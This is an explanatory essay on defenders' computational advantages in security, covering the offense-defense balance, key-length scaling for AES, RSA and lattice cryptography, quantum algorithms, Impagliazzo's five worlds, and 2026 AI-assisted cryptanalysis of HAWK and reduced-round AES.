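# Computational advantages for defenders, and whether more intelligence widens them

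## What a computational advantage for defenders is

A defender has a computational advantage when protecting something takes little computation but defeating the protection takes a great deal. Encryption is the standard example. A phone can encrypt a message in a fraction of a second, but an eavesdropper without the secret key may need more steps to read it than all the computers on Earth could perform. The gap between the computation the defender needs and the computation the attacker needs is a computational asymmetry.

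Few parts of computer security give defenders a large computational advantage. Elsewhere, attacking usually takes less work than defending, and the cryptographer Schneier judges in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (June 2026) that AI already has a superhuman ability to find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. It is an open question whether more intelligence on both sides would widen defenders' existing advantages, leave them unchanged or eliminate them, and the answer probably differs from one kind of defense to another.

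### Attackers, defenders and the balance between them

An attacker tries to make a system do something its owner has not permitted, such as give up data or stop working, and a defender tries to prevent that. Attackers include government hacking teams, criminals, thrill seekers and disgruntled employees. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) points out that the defender and the target may be different parties, since the companies that write and repair software do much of the defending for the people who run it.

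A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the reporting of such flaws, defines it in *Vulnerability* as conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. Programming mistakes, careless settings, and bad interactions between sound components can all create vulnerabilities. CERT/CC defines an exploit as "software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect". A patch is a code change that removes the flaw.

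The offense-defense balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend successfully. Robert Jervis proposed the idea for the study of war in 1978, as a way to judge how likely states are to fight. A rule of thumb for land war is that an invader needs three soldiers for each defender. Many people believe attackers have the advantage in computing, though Lohn finds no consensus. Definitions vary a little, but all concern the resources each side needs. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) refers to the relative ease of attacking and defending, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) to the investment each side needs to win. Lohn doubts that any single balance is worth defining.

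A computational asymmetry is one part of that balance, and a defender can have an enormous one and still lose. For example, a company may encrypt its files flawlessly and then give the password to a thief who asks for it.

Defending can also take more resources than attacking. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how AI has affected bug bounty programs, in which software makers pay outsiders to report flaws. A language model can write a plausible but false report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to establish that it is false. The paper also cites research on a more malicious variant, in which attackers submit patches that secretly add vulnerabilities. In that research, attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending, and automated defenses caught only about 62 percent of the attempts.

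### Why defense usually costs more

To break into a program, an attacker must find one usable flaw, and a single input that makes the program misbehave is enough to prove that the flaw exists. The defender must show that no input does this, which testing examples cannot prove because there are too many possible inputs to try. A program that reads a message of just 100 bytes can receive about 10^240 different messages. Saghir draws the same contrast in *The verification asymmetry* and cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

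In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called the prevention of all unauthorized use "a negative kind of requirement", hard to prove because one must show that every possible threat has been anticipated. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, went further, arguing that people can see that a system is insecure when it fails, but no observation can show that it is secure. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record neither shows that the password is safe nor refutes someone who insists that a thief will guess it one day. Defensive measures therefore accumulate, because each new attack is a reason to add a precaution and no evidence could justify dropping one.

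*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) illustrates how large the defender's disadvantage can be. Suppose a large program contains a million bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker who works 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug a year. A government defender with ten million hours of testing a year will find about 10,000, or 1 percent of the total, so the chance that they include the attacker's bug is also about 1 percent. (The paper mistakenly gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, ten times what its stated inputs yield.) The defender has tested for ten thousand times as many hours as the attacker and has still almost certainly missed the attacker's bug. For an even chance of finding it, the defender would need nearly 700 million hours.

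Anderson allows that perhaps only one bug in a hundred affects security. The attacker then needs a hundred volunteers, or some trading on a grey market, but this is still only a hundredth of the defender's effort.

The weak point in the calculation is its assumption that both sides find bugs at random. Lohn gives the example of a superior defensive AI agent that finds and fixes a million weaknesses, and an inferior offensive agent that finds a thousand. If the defender's agent missed even one of those thousand, the attacker has a way in. But if it found them all, the attacker has nothing and needs an agent as good as the defender's. The size of the attacker's natural advantage therefore depends heavily on how much the two searches overlap, which is an empirical question.

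Gaynor's *The worst truism in information security* objects to the idea that a defender's job is to leave no vulnerabilities. Many useful measures remove no vulnerabilities. Splitting a program into separate compartments may force an intruder to find and chain together several flaws, and good monitoring shortens the time an intruder has to do damage. Inside a network, the burden of avoiding every mistake can even shift to the attacker. As Lohn notes, the attacker may have to get past a firewall, an antivirus program and a monitoring system, and one misstep can end the attempt.

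Some experimental evidence also counts against assuming that attackers always have the advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI agents to attack and defend live systems in contests. When a defense counted only if it kept the defender's services running, defenders' success rate did not differ significantly from the rate at which attackers broke in. There may still have been a difference too small to detect, and the agents of 2025 were much weaker than today's.

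### Two ways out

One way for defenders to gain an advantage is to make each attack take far more computation than the defense. Encryption does this. A key that opens the message certainly exists, and the attacker knows exactly what form it takes, but the message is protected by the amount of computation needed to find that key.

The other escape is to remove a whole class of attacks at once, so that the defender no longer has to find each flaw before an attacker does. Anderson suggested that a single change might eliminate many bugs. If half of the dangerous ones are stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into machine instructions) might eliminate them all. Engineers might also shrink the part of the system that security depends on until people could find every bug in it. Anderson expected little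 from this second approach, because a small, strict core would make applications harder to write and drive developers to a rival platform.

Memory-safe languages, which stop a program from accessing memory it isn't allowed to use, follow the first idea. Sandboxes limit what even a hostile program can reach, so engineers can concentrate on securing the sandbox's boundary. Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification, addresses the "for every input" claim directly, because a proof can cover 10^240 messages without testing any of them.

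In Anderson's model, removing half of the bugs only doubles the time an attacker needs to find one, from one year to two. Removing 99 percent multiplies it by a hundred, an effort a determined government could still make. The attacker runs out of bugs to find only when a whole class of them is eliminated, or when what remains is small enough to inspect.

### How fast costs grow

Whether an attack is merely difficult or hopeless depends on how the work it requires grows with the size of the problem, n. For encryption, n might be the length of the key in bits. With linear growth, doubling n doubles the work. With polynomial growth, the work follows a fixed power of n; if it follows n^2, doubling n quadruples the work. With exponential growth, n is in the exponent; if the work follows 2^n, adding one to n doubles it. Subexponential growth, as cryptographers commonly use the term, eventually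 exceeds every fixed power of n but stays below exponential growth, as 2^√n does.

If the attacker's computers become 1,024 times faster, the defender must increase n from 256 to the value in the last column of the table to keep the attack as slow as before.

| Growth | Attacker's steps | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 | n = 1,024 | New size needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | n | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 262,144 |
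| Polynomial | n^2 | 256 | 4,096 | 65,536 | about 1 million | 8,192 |
| Subexponential | 2^√n | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | about 4 billion | 676 |
| Exponential | 2^n | 65,536 | about 2 × 10^19 | about 10^77 | about 2 × 10^308 | 266 |

A machine that performs a trillion steps a second would finish 2^64 steps in about seven months, but 2^256 steps would take it more than 10^57 years. Schneier roughly estimates that doubling the length of a key at most doubles the defender's work, while the attacker's work grows exponentially. Ten extra bits therefore offset a thousandfold improvement in the attacker's hardware and add almost no work for the defender.

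### What "more intelligence" could mean

The phrase covers at least three different things, and they act on these costs in different ways.

Applying more computation to known methods does not change the growth rates. An AI system that runs more machines, or uses them more efficiently, finishes the same steps sooner. Lohn counts this among the hard limits that would constrain even an extremely advanced intelligence. Guessing a random password takes a certain number of guesses on average, and nobody can make them faster than the available computers allow.

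Better methods can move a problem from one row of the table to another. Suppose a problem used to take 2^n steps to solve, and a mathematician, human or artificial, discovers how to solve it in 2^√n. At n = 256, the attack falls from about 10^77 steps to 65,536, which an old laptop can handle. Lohn notes that most encryption in use today has no proof of security. Experts believe it is difficult to break, but a sufficiently intelligent AI could prove them wrong. Such an AI might also help design replacements that have proofs.

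More rigor in building systems mainly helps the defender. Lohn argues that even a superintelligent AI cannot directly break software that has been formally proved secure. It has to attack the assumptions behind the proof, such as the assumption that the hardware works as described, and guarding those is a smaller job than guarding everything. The assumptions still leave the software exposed, however. Herley observes that every security proof starts from beliefs about what an attacker cannot do, and that people learn such a belief was false when an attack succeeds.

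Rigor also affects how quickly AI improves at attack and defense. Saghir argues that offense provides a better training signal. An attacker learns at once whether an exploit works, while a defensive system that reports "all clear" may have missed an intrusion that goes undiscovered for months. Saghir infers that AI's offensive skill could outpace its defensive skill. This seems right for monitoring and judging alerts, but much less so for proof. A computer can check a finished proof mechanically, so AI gets a training signal as clean as the attacker's wherever a defender can state the goal as a theorem.

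### The test for a widening gap

Both sides will have AI, often the same AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, for example, that tools that detect vulnerabilities may also help malicious users find and exploit them. Comparing a stronger attacker with an unchanged defender, or the reverse, therefore proves little. The test for each defense is whether the attacker's work grows faster than the defender's when both sides improve.

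When a defense takes computation proportional to n and both sides get a thousand times more computation, the defender can make n a thousand times larger. If the attack also takes computation proportional to n, the attacker can keep up and the balance stays the same. If the attack takes n^2 steps, it now needs a million times more computation, so the attacker falls behind by a factor of a thousand. If it takes 2^n steps, the attacker falls behind by a factor that grows exponentially with n. A new method of attack can undo any of these results, so we have to apply the test separately to each of the three kinds of added intelligence.

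The answer is less simple for bug searches, where more effort on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. In Anderson's example, the attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find each bug that the defender has missed. If both budgets grow a hundredfold, and the defender fixes every bug it finds without adding new ones, the attacker needs only about 2,700 hours per bug. With 100,000 hours available, it can then find about 37 usable bugs instead of one. If the original budgets grow a thousandfold, each bug takes 22 million hours to find, far more than the attacker's one million. Garfinkel and Dafoe derived this pattern more generally in 2019. The later stage arrives only if defenders spend the money, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* warns that many companies may not.

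## How encryption makes attacks cost more than defense

### One shared secret key

In symmetric encryption, two people share one secret key, which they use to encrypt and decrypt their messages. The key is a string of k random bits, so it has 2^k possible values. The usual method is AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), which takes keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. AES cuts a message into blocks of 128 bits and puts each block through a series of rounds. A typical round replaces every byte with another from a fixed table, shuffles and blends the bytes, and mixes in some bits derived from the key. Anyone with the key can run the rounds backward to recover the message, which looks like random noise to everyone else.

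A longer key requires little extra computation from the user. AES runs 10 rounds with a 128-bit key, 12 with a 192-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. Schneier (2009) therefore estimates in *The Doghouse* that AES-192 is about 20 percent slower than AES-128, and AES-256 about 40 percent slower. Blowfish, an older cipher, runs at the same speed with any key length.

If nobody has found a weakness in the cipher, an attacker has to try keys until one makes the message readable. For a k-bit key, this brute-force attack takes up to 2^k trials, and half that on average. Encrypting with a 256-bit key takes 40 percent more time than with a 128-bit key, but it multiplies the attacker's work by 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38.

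If an attacker gets a computer a million times faster, a key 20 bits longer makes the attack slightly slower than before, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. AES has no 148-bit key, so a user of AES-128 would move to AES-192, which offsets a speedup of 2^64. Ordinary progress in hardware requires smaller increases. Orman and Hoffman (2004) allowed for it in *Determining Strengths For Public Keys Used For Exchanging Symmetric Keys* by adding two-thirds of a bit per year to the 90 bits that experts had recommended in 1996. On that schedule, the recommendation for 2026 would be 110 bits.

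These figures apply only to guessing random keys. A password made up by a person is much easier to guess than its length suggests, and a bug in the encryption software may expose the key.

### Why nobody can search 256-bit keys

The computers that maintain bitcoin form one of the largest brute-force machines ever built. The cryptographer Jaques (2024) estimates that they compute about 2^69 hashes (simple scrambling operations) per second. If they tested one key per hash instead, they would try every 64-bit key in a thirtieth of a second, every 128-bit key in 18 billion years, and every 256-bit key in about 6 × 10^48 years.

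Lenstra, Kleinjung and Thomé's *Universal security* translates key lengths into the energy needed to break them. They start from a computation that finished in 2009 and used about half a million kilowatt-hours, enough to bring two Olympic swimming pools to a boil. They rate it at 66 bits, and each further bit doubles the energy.

| Symmetric key | Energy needed to break it |
|---|---|
| 65 bits | Boil one Olympic swimming pool |
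| 90 bits | Boil Lake Geneva |
| 114 bits | Boil all the water on Earth |
| 140 bits | The Sun's entire output for a year |
| 256 bits | The mass of the observable universe, converted to energy |

Cook calculates in *Measuring cryptographic strength in liters of boiling water* that the world's energy production for a year would be enough to break a key of about 91 bits. Computers have become more efficient since 2009, but a thousandfold gain in efficiency would raise the key length in each row by only ten bits.

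Schneier argued in 1996 that energy limits brute-force key searches, whatever hardware the attacker uses. Thermodynamics appears to set a minimum energy for changing a stored bit. At the temperature of deep space, the Sun's annual output could power about 2.7 × 10^56 changes, enough to run a counter through every 187-bit number. A typical supernova could run the counter through every 219-bit number, with no energy left to test keys. Goldberg (2001), in *septillion operations per second*, objected that the minimum applies to erasing bits, and that reversible computing can use less. That weakens the energy argument, but the attacker still needs enough time to search the keys. If each of the roughly 10^50 atoms in the Earth were a computer testing a trillion keys per second, searching all 256-bit keys would take 37 million years.

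Making keys longer than 256 bits adds little security, because nobody attacks a 256-bit key by trying every value. Attackers instead look for a flaw in the cipher's design that allows a shortcut, or they steal the key. Schneier mocked a product that advertised a 49,152-bit key. A longer key helps against a shortcut only if the shortcut saves a modest amount of work, and Schneier recommends 256 bits over 128 partly to protect against that case.

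### Agreeing on a key in public

Symmetric encryption works only between people who already share a key. Traditionally, a trusted courier delivers the key, which is impractical for a shopper and an online store that have never dealt with each other. In *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels*, Merkle (1978) showed that two strangers can agree on a key even while an eavesdropper hears everything they send. The method uses puzzles, which are encrypted messages with keys short enough to find by brute force.

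1. Alice makes N puzzles. Each one hides a random identification number and a random secret key, and takes about N steps to solve.
2. Alice sends all N puzzles to Bob, who picks one at random and solves it.
3. Bob sends back the identification number from that puzzle. Alice looks up which secret key goes with it, and the two now share that key.

The eavesdropper has seen all the puzzles and the identification number, but can't tell which puzzle the number came from without solving puzzles until it turns up. That takes about N/2 puzzles at N steps each, or N²/2 steps in total, while Alice and Bob have each done about N steps. If N is a million and everyone's computer performs a million steps per second, Alice and Bob each need about a second, and the eavesdropper needs nearly six days.

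Six days is a real advantage, but a small one compared with what AES provides. To make the eavesdropper perform 2^128 steps, Alice and Bob would each have to perform about 2^64, and Alice would have to send about 18 billion billion puzzles. If the attacker's computer were a million times faster, Alice and Bob would have to do a thousand times more work to stay equally safe, while users of symmetric encryption would only have to add 20 bits to their key.

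Merkle saw no reason why a method with an exponential gap should not exist, but a good cipher alone can't provide one. In 2009 Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody proved that if strangers agree on a key using only an idealized scrambling function, with no mathematical structure to exploit, an eavesdropper never needs more than about the square of the strangers' effort. Public-key encryption achieves a larger gap by using problems that do have structure. Attackers can exploit that structure too, so public keys usually have to be longer than symmetric ones.

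### RSA and factoring

RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product appears to be hard. A toy version uses the primes 3 and 11. The owner publishes their product, 33, and an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the third power, getting 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The owner raises 31 to a secret exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets back 4 as the remainder. The secret exponent is 7 because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, which is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can therefore calculate the secret exponent. Nobody has publicly shown a way to split a product that is 3,072 bits long.

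The security of RSA therefore depends on a hardness assumption, an unproven belief that no efficient method solves a given mathematical problem. There are much faster ways to factor a number than trying every possible divisor. The number field sieve, the fastest known method for large numbers on ordinary computers, looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number to be factored. For 33, the numbers 7 and 4 work, because 49 and 16 both leave a remainder of 16. The difference between the squares is (7 − 4) × (7 + 4), which gives the factors 3 and 11. Searching for such a pair directly is hopeless with large numbers. The sieve instead collects many numbers that are products of small primes, then multiplies some of them together so that every prime appears an even number of times, which makes the result a square.

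For a number n, the cost of the sieve grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is subexponential growth. The formula is reliable only for comparisons, so Lenstra and colleagues calibrate it against the computation behind their swimming pools, which was the factoring of a 768-bit number. It took about 2,000 processor cores a year. According to the formula, a 3,072-bit number takes about 2^62 times as much work. Adding 62 to the 66 bits of the 768-bit number gives 128, so 3,072-bit RSA has a security level of about 128 bits.

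NIST, the US standards agency, matches key lengths in the same way. The table follows its recommendations as Wikipedia reproduces them.

| Security level | Symmetric key | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 128 | 3,072 | 256 to 383 |
| 192 bits | 192 | 7,680 | 384 or more |

For 256-bit security, Lenstra and colleagues estimate that RSA needs a 14,954-bit key. An AES user could offset an attacker a million times faster by adding 20 bits to the key, while an RSA user with a 3,072-bit key would have to add about 1,200. With textbook arithmetic, decryption time grows as the cube of the key length, so the longer RSA key takes about two and a half times as long to decrypt with. RSA still gives the defender a large advantage, though a smaller one than AES does.

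Elliptic-curve systems can use shorter keys. The user repeatedly adds a point on a curve to itself, a secret number of times, and publishes the resulting point. Recovering the secret number is the discrete logarithm problem. For well-chosen curves, the best published method on an ordinary computer takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible secrets, so a 256-bit curve gives about 128 bits of security. That estimate may already be out of date. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report a US government statement that AI companies have made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The statement doesn't identify the systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident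 about what the same guidance implies.

Public-key encryption is slow, so most systems use it only to agree on a symmetric key and then encrypt the messages with AES. An attacker can read the messages by breaking either the public-key encryption or AES. Lenstra and colleagues have seen practitioners combine 256-bit AES with 512-bit RSA and expect 256 bits of security, although researchers had factored a 512-bit number by 1999.

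### What quantum computers would change

A quantum computer can hold a combination of many possible values, but it can make the wrong answers cancel out only for problems with a suitable structure. The two quantum algorithms that matter most for encryption have very different effects on it.

Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, factors a number by finding the period of a repeating pattern. For example, dividing successive powers of 10 by 33 leaves remainders of 10, 1, 10, 1 and so on, so the period is 2. Raising 10 to half that period gives 10, and subtracting and adding one gives 9 and 11. The first shares the factor 3 with 33, and the second shares the factor 11. For a number thousands of bits long, the pattern may take longer to repeat than an ordinary computer could ever follow, but a quantum computer can find the period in a polynomial number of steps. A similar method solves the discrete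 logarithm problem, including on elliptic curves.

Longer keys offer little protection against Shor's algorithm. With simple arithmetic, the number of operations it needs grows as roughly the cube of the key length, so doubling the key requires only about eight times as many. Valsorda's *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* cites a 2026 estimate that breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve would take about 70 million basic quantum operations, or minutes on a suitable machine. No such machine is publicly known to exist.

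Grover's algorithm speeds up brute force. It finds the right answer among N possibilities in about 0.79 × √N steps, or close to 2^64 for a 128-bit key. Taken at face value, this halves the security level of every symmetric cipher, so a defender would have to double the key length to restore it.

In practice the loss is much smaller, because the steps of a Grover search have to happen one after another. Ordinary brute force divides perfectly among machines, so each of 65,536 computers does 1/65,536 of the work. If 65,536 quantum computers split the keys in a Grover search, each does 1/256 of the work, because the work grows with the square root of the number of keys. The total work rises from 2^64 steps to 2^72.

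Valsorda calculates that finishing the search against AES-128 in ten years would take about 140 trillion quantum computers, each performing a million operations per second without an error. By Valsorda's measure, the attack takes 2^78 times as much computation as using Shor's algorithm against a 256-bit curve. NIST agrees that AES-128 is safe and uses it as the benchmark for the lowest of its five categories of post-quantum security.

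### Lattices and learning with errors

Post-quantum cryptography needs public-key schemes based on problems that Shor's algorithm doesn't solve. The leading candidates use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and many of them rely on a problem called learning with errors.

The owner of the key picks a secret list of n numbers and publishes a large set of equations about them. Each equation lists random multipliers for the secret numbers and gives the resulting total, with a small random error added. All arithmetic wraps around at some limit q, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. Without the errors, anyone could find the secret with school algebra in about n^3 steps. But solving the equations requires combining them, and the errors grow with each combination until they hide the answer.

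To encrypt one bit, a sender adds up a random selection of the published equations. If the bit is 1, the sender also adds q/2 to the total. The owner uses the secret numbers to calculate what the total would be without the errors or the added q/2, then subtracts it. Suppose q is 1,000 and the errors add up to 30. The owner is left with 30 if the bit was 0 and 530 if it was 1, and can easily tell them apart. An eavesdropper can't calculate the number to subtract, so both cases look random.

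Finding the secret amounts to finding the grid point closest to a given point that lies slightly off the grid. With suitably chosen errors, the best known attacks on the general problem take time exponential in the number of dimensions, even on a quantum computer. Oded Regev introduced the problem in 2005 and proved that an efficient method for solving random instances would give an efficient quantum method for the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. No comparable proof is known for factoring.

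NIST's standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, use lattices with a repeating structure. This structure makes the keys much smaller, though a public key for ML-KEM-768, the commonly used version, still takes 1,184 bytes, about three times as much as a 3,072-bit RSA number. The structure might also help an attacker. Lattice methods have had less scrutiny than factoring, and as late as the 2010s Lenstra and colleagues left them out of their comparison because they "still escape proper analysis". Engineers allow for this by choosing larger sizes than they need. Valsorda explains that engineers use ML-KEM-768, which is in NIST's third security category, so that it will remain at least as strong as AES-128 if attacks improve modestly.

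### One-way functions and Impagliazzo's five worlds

Except for the simplest uses of a shared key, these systems depend on particular problems, but they all require a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A computer can calculate f(x) in polynomial time, but given f(x) for a random x, any polynomial-time method has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it, meaning a chance that shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the input's length. Multiplying two large random primes is a candidate, but nobody has proved that any one-way function exists.

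The question is closely related to whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Finding an encryption key is in NP because an attacker who has a message in both plain and encrypted form can quickly check whether a proposed key turns one into the other. If P equals NP, the attacker can also find the key efficiently. More generally, Kabanets and Andrews (2011) explain in *Impagliazzo’s Five Worlds* that if P equals NP, anyone can efficiently reverse any function that is easy to compute. Secure encryption with short keys therefore requires that P not equal NP.

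The computer scientist Impagliazzo's 1995 paper *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* describes five possible worlds, all consistent with what mathematicians knew at the time. It illustrates them with a story about Carl Friedrich Gauss, who as a schoolboy embarrassed his teacher by instantly adding the numbers from 1 to 100. The teacher, whom Impagliazzo calls Grouse, wants revenge and needs a problem that he can solve but Gauss can't.

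| World | What is true there | Can Grouse stump Gauss? | Possible encryption with short keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or nearly so | No | None |
| Heuristica | Hard problems exist but are hard to find | Only after a search that takes Grouse longer than Gauss | None of practical use |
| Pessiland | Hard problems are easy to find, but one-way functions don't exist | Yes, but Grouse can't solve them either | None |
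| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption is impossible | Yes | Symmetric only |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | Yes, and Grouse can share the answer with a classmate while Gauss listens | Symmetric and public-key |

A proof that P does not equal NP would leave open which of the last four worlds we live in. The definition of NP concerns a problem's hardest cases, and in Heuristica those cases are so rare that randomly chosen keys would almost never produce one. Pessiland has many hard problems, but no way to generate them with known answers, which encryption needs so that the intended reader can solve them. A one-way function f provides such problems, because someone who picks x and computes f(x) already knows the answer to a hard problem, which is to find x from f(x). Even in Minicrypt, where one-way functions exist, strangers who agree on a key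 in public can get only a small advantage over an eavesdropper, like the one Merkle's puzzles offer.

Aaronson noted in *Every call* (November 27, 2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP would make it possible for the first time to prove modern cryptography secure, but would not be enough on its own. It also wouldn't establish the security of any particular key length. "Polynomial" and "exponential" describe how computing time grows as keys get longer, so a function could be one-way in theory even if its 128-bit version were easy to reverse. For many public-key systems, cryptographers can prove that breaking the system efficiently would mean solving some mathematical problem efficiently. Hurst points out that we still don't know how hard that problem is.

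Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world but called public-key cryptography "fragile at best". All the secure systems then known depended on factoring or discrete logarithms, and there was no candidate to replace them if both became easy. Lattice problems are now a candidate, but his other reason for caution still applies. People believed factoring and discrete logarithms were hard because they had failed to solve them for about twenty years, while the methods improved a great deal.

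The description of the five worlds also makes the simplifying assumption that the inhabitants know any efficient algorithm that exists. We don't have that knowledge, so we could be living in Algorithmica, with our secrets safe only because nobody has found the right algorithm. Greater intelligence can reveal which world we live in but can't change it. A more intelligent attacker gains little if a hardness assumption is true, but if it is false, the defender's advantage lasts only until someone discovers the attack.

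### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is one kind of encryption that would stay secure even in Algorithmica. It uses a random key that is as long as the message and that the two parties use only once. The letters are numbered from 0 to 25, and the sender adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, going back to 0 after 25. The key QDJX turns STAY into IWJV, and the key DLFR turns FLEE into IWJV too. Every possible four-letter message has exactly one key that turns it into IWJV, and all the keys are equally likely.

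An attacker with unlimited computing power can try all 456,976 keys for a four-letter message encrypted with a one-time pad. This produces every possible four-letter message, and the attacker can't tell which is right. By contrast, when a short key encrypts a long message, usually only one key gives readable text, so an attacker can recognize success. Because an attacker can't check guesses against a one-time pad, its security doesn't depend on any problem being hard to compute, and even a proof that P equals NP would not weaken it.

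A one-time pad needs a key as long as the messages it encrypts. To send a gigabyte of messages, the two parties must first share a gigabyte of random key by some secure route, such as Merkle's courier. They also can't safely use a pad twice. If they do, an eavesdropper can subtract one encrypted message from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two messages. The patterns of ordinary language are often enough to separate them. Nearly everyone is better off using a short key and relying on a hardness assumption.

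### What an attacker's discovery costs the defender

The damage from a new method of attack depends on how it changes the growth of the attacker's work with key length. The table starts from an ideal cipher, where the attacker needs 2^128 steps to break a 128-bit key, and shows how long the key would have to be to require the same work under each new method.

| Discovery | Attacker's steps for a k-bit key | Key length needed |
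|---|---|---|
| None | 2^k | 128 bits |
| Constant speedup of about 1,000 | 2^k / 1,000 | 138 bits |
| Halved exponent | 2^(k/2) | 256 bits |
| Subexponential attack, as in factoring | As for the number field sieve | about 3,072 bits |
| Polynomial attack | k^3 | about 7 trillion bits |

Speeding up an attack by a constant factor reduces a key's security by a few bits. Even a notable research result of this kind may give users no reason to change their keys if they left some margin.

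If an attack halves the exponent in the work needed to find a key, defenders can restore the full exponential gap by doubling the key's length, which is practical. Grover's algorithm would halve the exponent if its steps could run in parallel without adding to the total work. Cryptographers already accept a halved exponent in some places, such as hashing. Finding two inputs with the same hash takes only about 2^(h/2) trials for a hash of h bits, so they use 256-bit hashes to get 128 bits of security.

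A practical polynomial-time attack effectively removes the gap. A key of 7 trillion bits would fill most of a one-terabyte disk, and every user would need such a key. The attacker's work would still grow faster than the length of the key, but this advantage is like the one Merkle's puzzles gave, and no more convenient. The defender's only good option is to switch to a different problem, as the world is now doing by moving from RSA and elliptic curves to lattices. Not every polynomial-time attack is practical. One that took k^100 steps to break a k-bit key would need 2^700 steps for a 128-bit key, far more than brute force.

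A new attack can also expose messages sent before it was discovered. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a method exists, and adopting a longer key or better algorithm later won't protect those recordings. The defender therefore has to choose a security margin before knowing what the attacker will discover. Switching is also slow. Valsorda cites a draft NIST plan to disallow the public-key methods vulnerable to quantum computers from 2035, and German advice not to rely on them alone for agreeing on keys after 2031. If a message sent in 2026 must stay secret for twenty years, a practical attack in 2040 would expose it too soon, even if the encryption was sound when the message was sent.

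## What AI has done to encryption's hard problems

In the second half of 2026, AI models found weaknesses in cryptography that human experts had missed for years. None of the published attacks breaks a system in use, and they differ greatly in how serious they would be for a defender. AI companies are keeping other discoveries secret, and the US government has urged a faster move away from older public-key systems because of those discoveries.

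### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, in which the owner of a secret key signs a file and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in May 2026 NIST advanced nine candidates to the third round of a contest for new signature standards, and that HAWK was the only lattice scheme among them. It had survived two years of expert review. In July the AI company Anthropic announced that one of its researchers, working with the model Claude Mythos Preview, had found a much faster way to recover HAWK's secret keys.

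To recover a key, an attacker has to find the hidden transformation that turns one lattice into another. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry would make this easier. (A symmetry moves a lattice onto itself, as a quarter turn does to a square grid.) The attacker would then only need to find a short vector in a lattice with about half as many dimensions. That search takes time exponential in the number of dimensions, so halving the dimensions roughly halves the exponent. Van Gent and Pulles had left open whether an attacker could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice, and Claude found one.

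According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the expected work to break HAWK-256, the smallest version, fell by a factor of 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. On a machine that performed a trillion steps a second, the attack would take a quarter of a second instead of seven months. HAWK's designers offered this version only as a target for attackers. HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, the versions they proposed for use, are still impractical to break, but users would have to double the key size to regain the security they expected. Anthropic notes that doubling it would remove many of the reasons for choosing HAWK.

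Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for its models. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One rejected the central idea as infeasible, but another made it work. The result was easy to check because a program that carries out the attack either recovers the secret key or doesn't.

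### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's other main result in July is a faster attack on a version of AES-128 with 7 rounds instead of the full 10. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. The new attack is between 200 and 800 times faster than the best earlier one, which reduces the 7-round version's security by 8 to 10 bits.

The attack builds a large table of partial results in advance and looks values up in it. In earlier versions, one stage had to look up each of 256 possible values. Claude devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so a single lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but further optimizations offset most of the extra time. The attack remains impossible in practice because the attacker must first get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choosing, which is more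 than 10^32 bytes of data.

This result also cost about $100,000. In its first runs, the model kept concluding that the existing attacks could not be improved. The researcher sent it few messages, mostly telling it to keep looking for hard, original ideas. The model reached the central idea after three days and had the result in a week. The attack is too large to test by running it, so two researchers spent nearly a month confirming the result.

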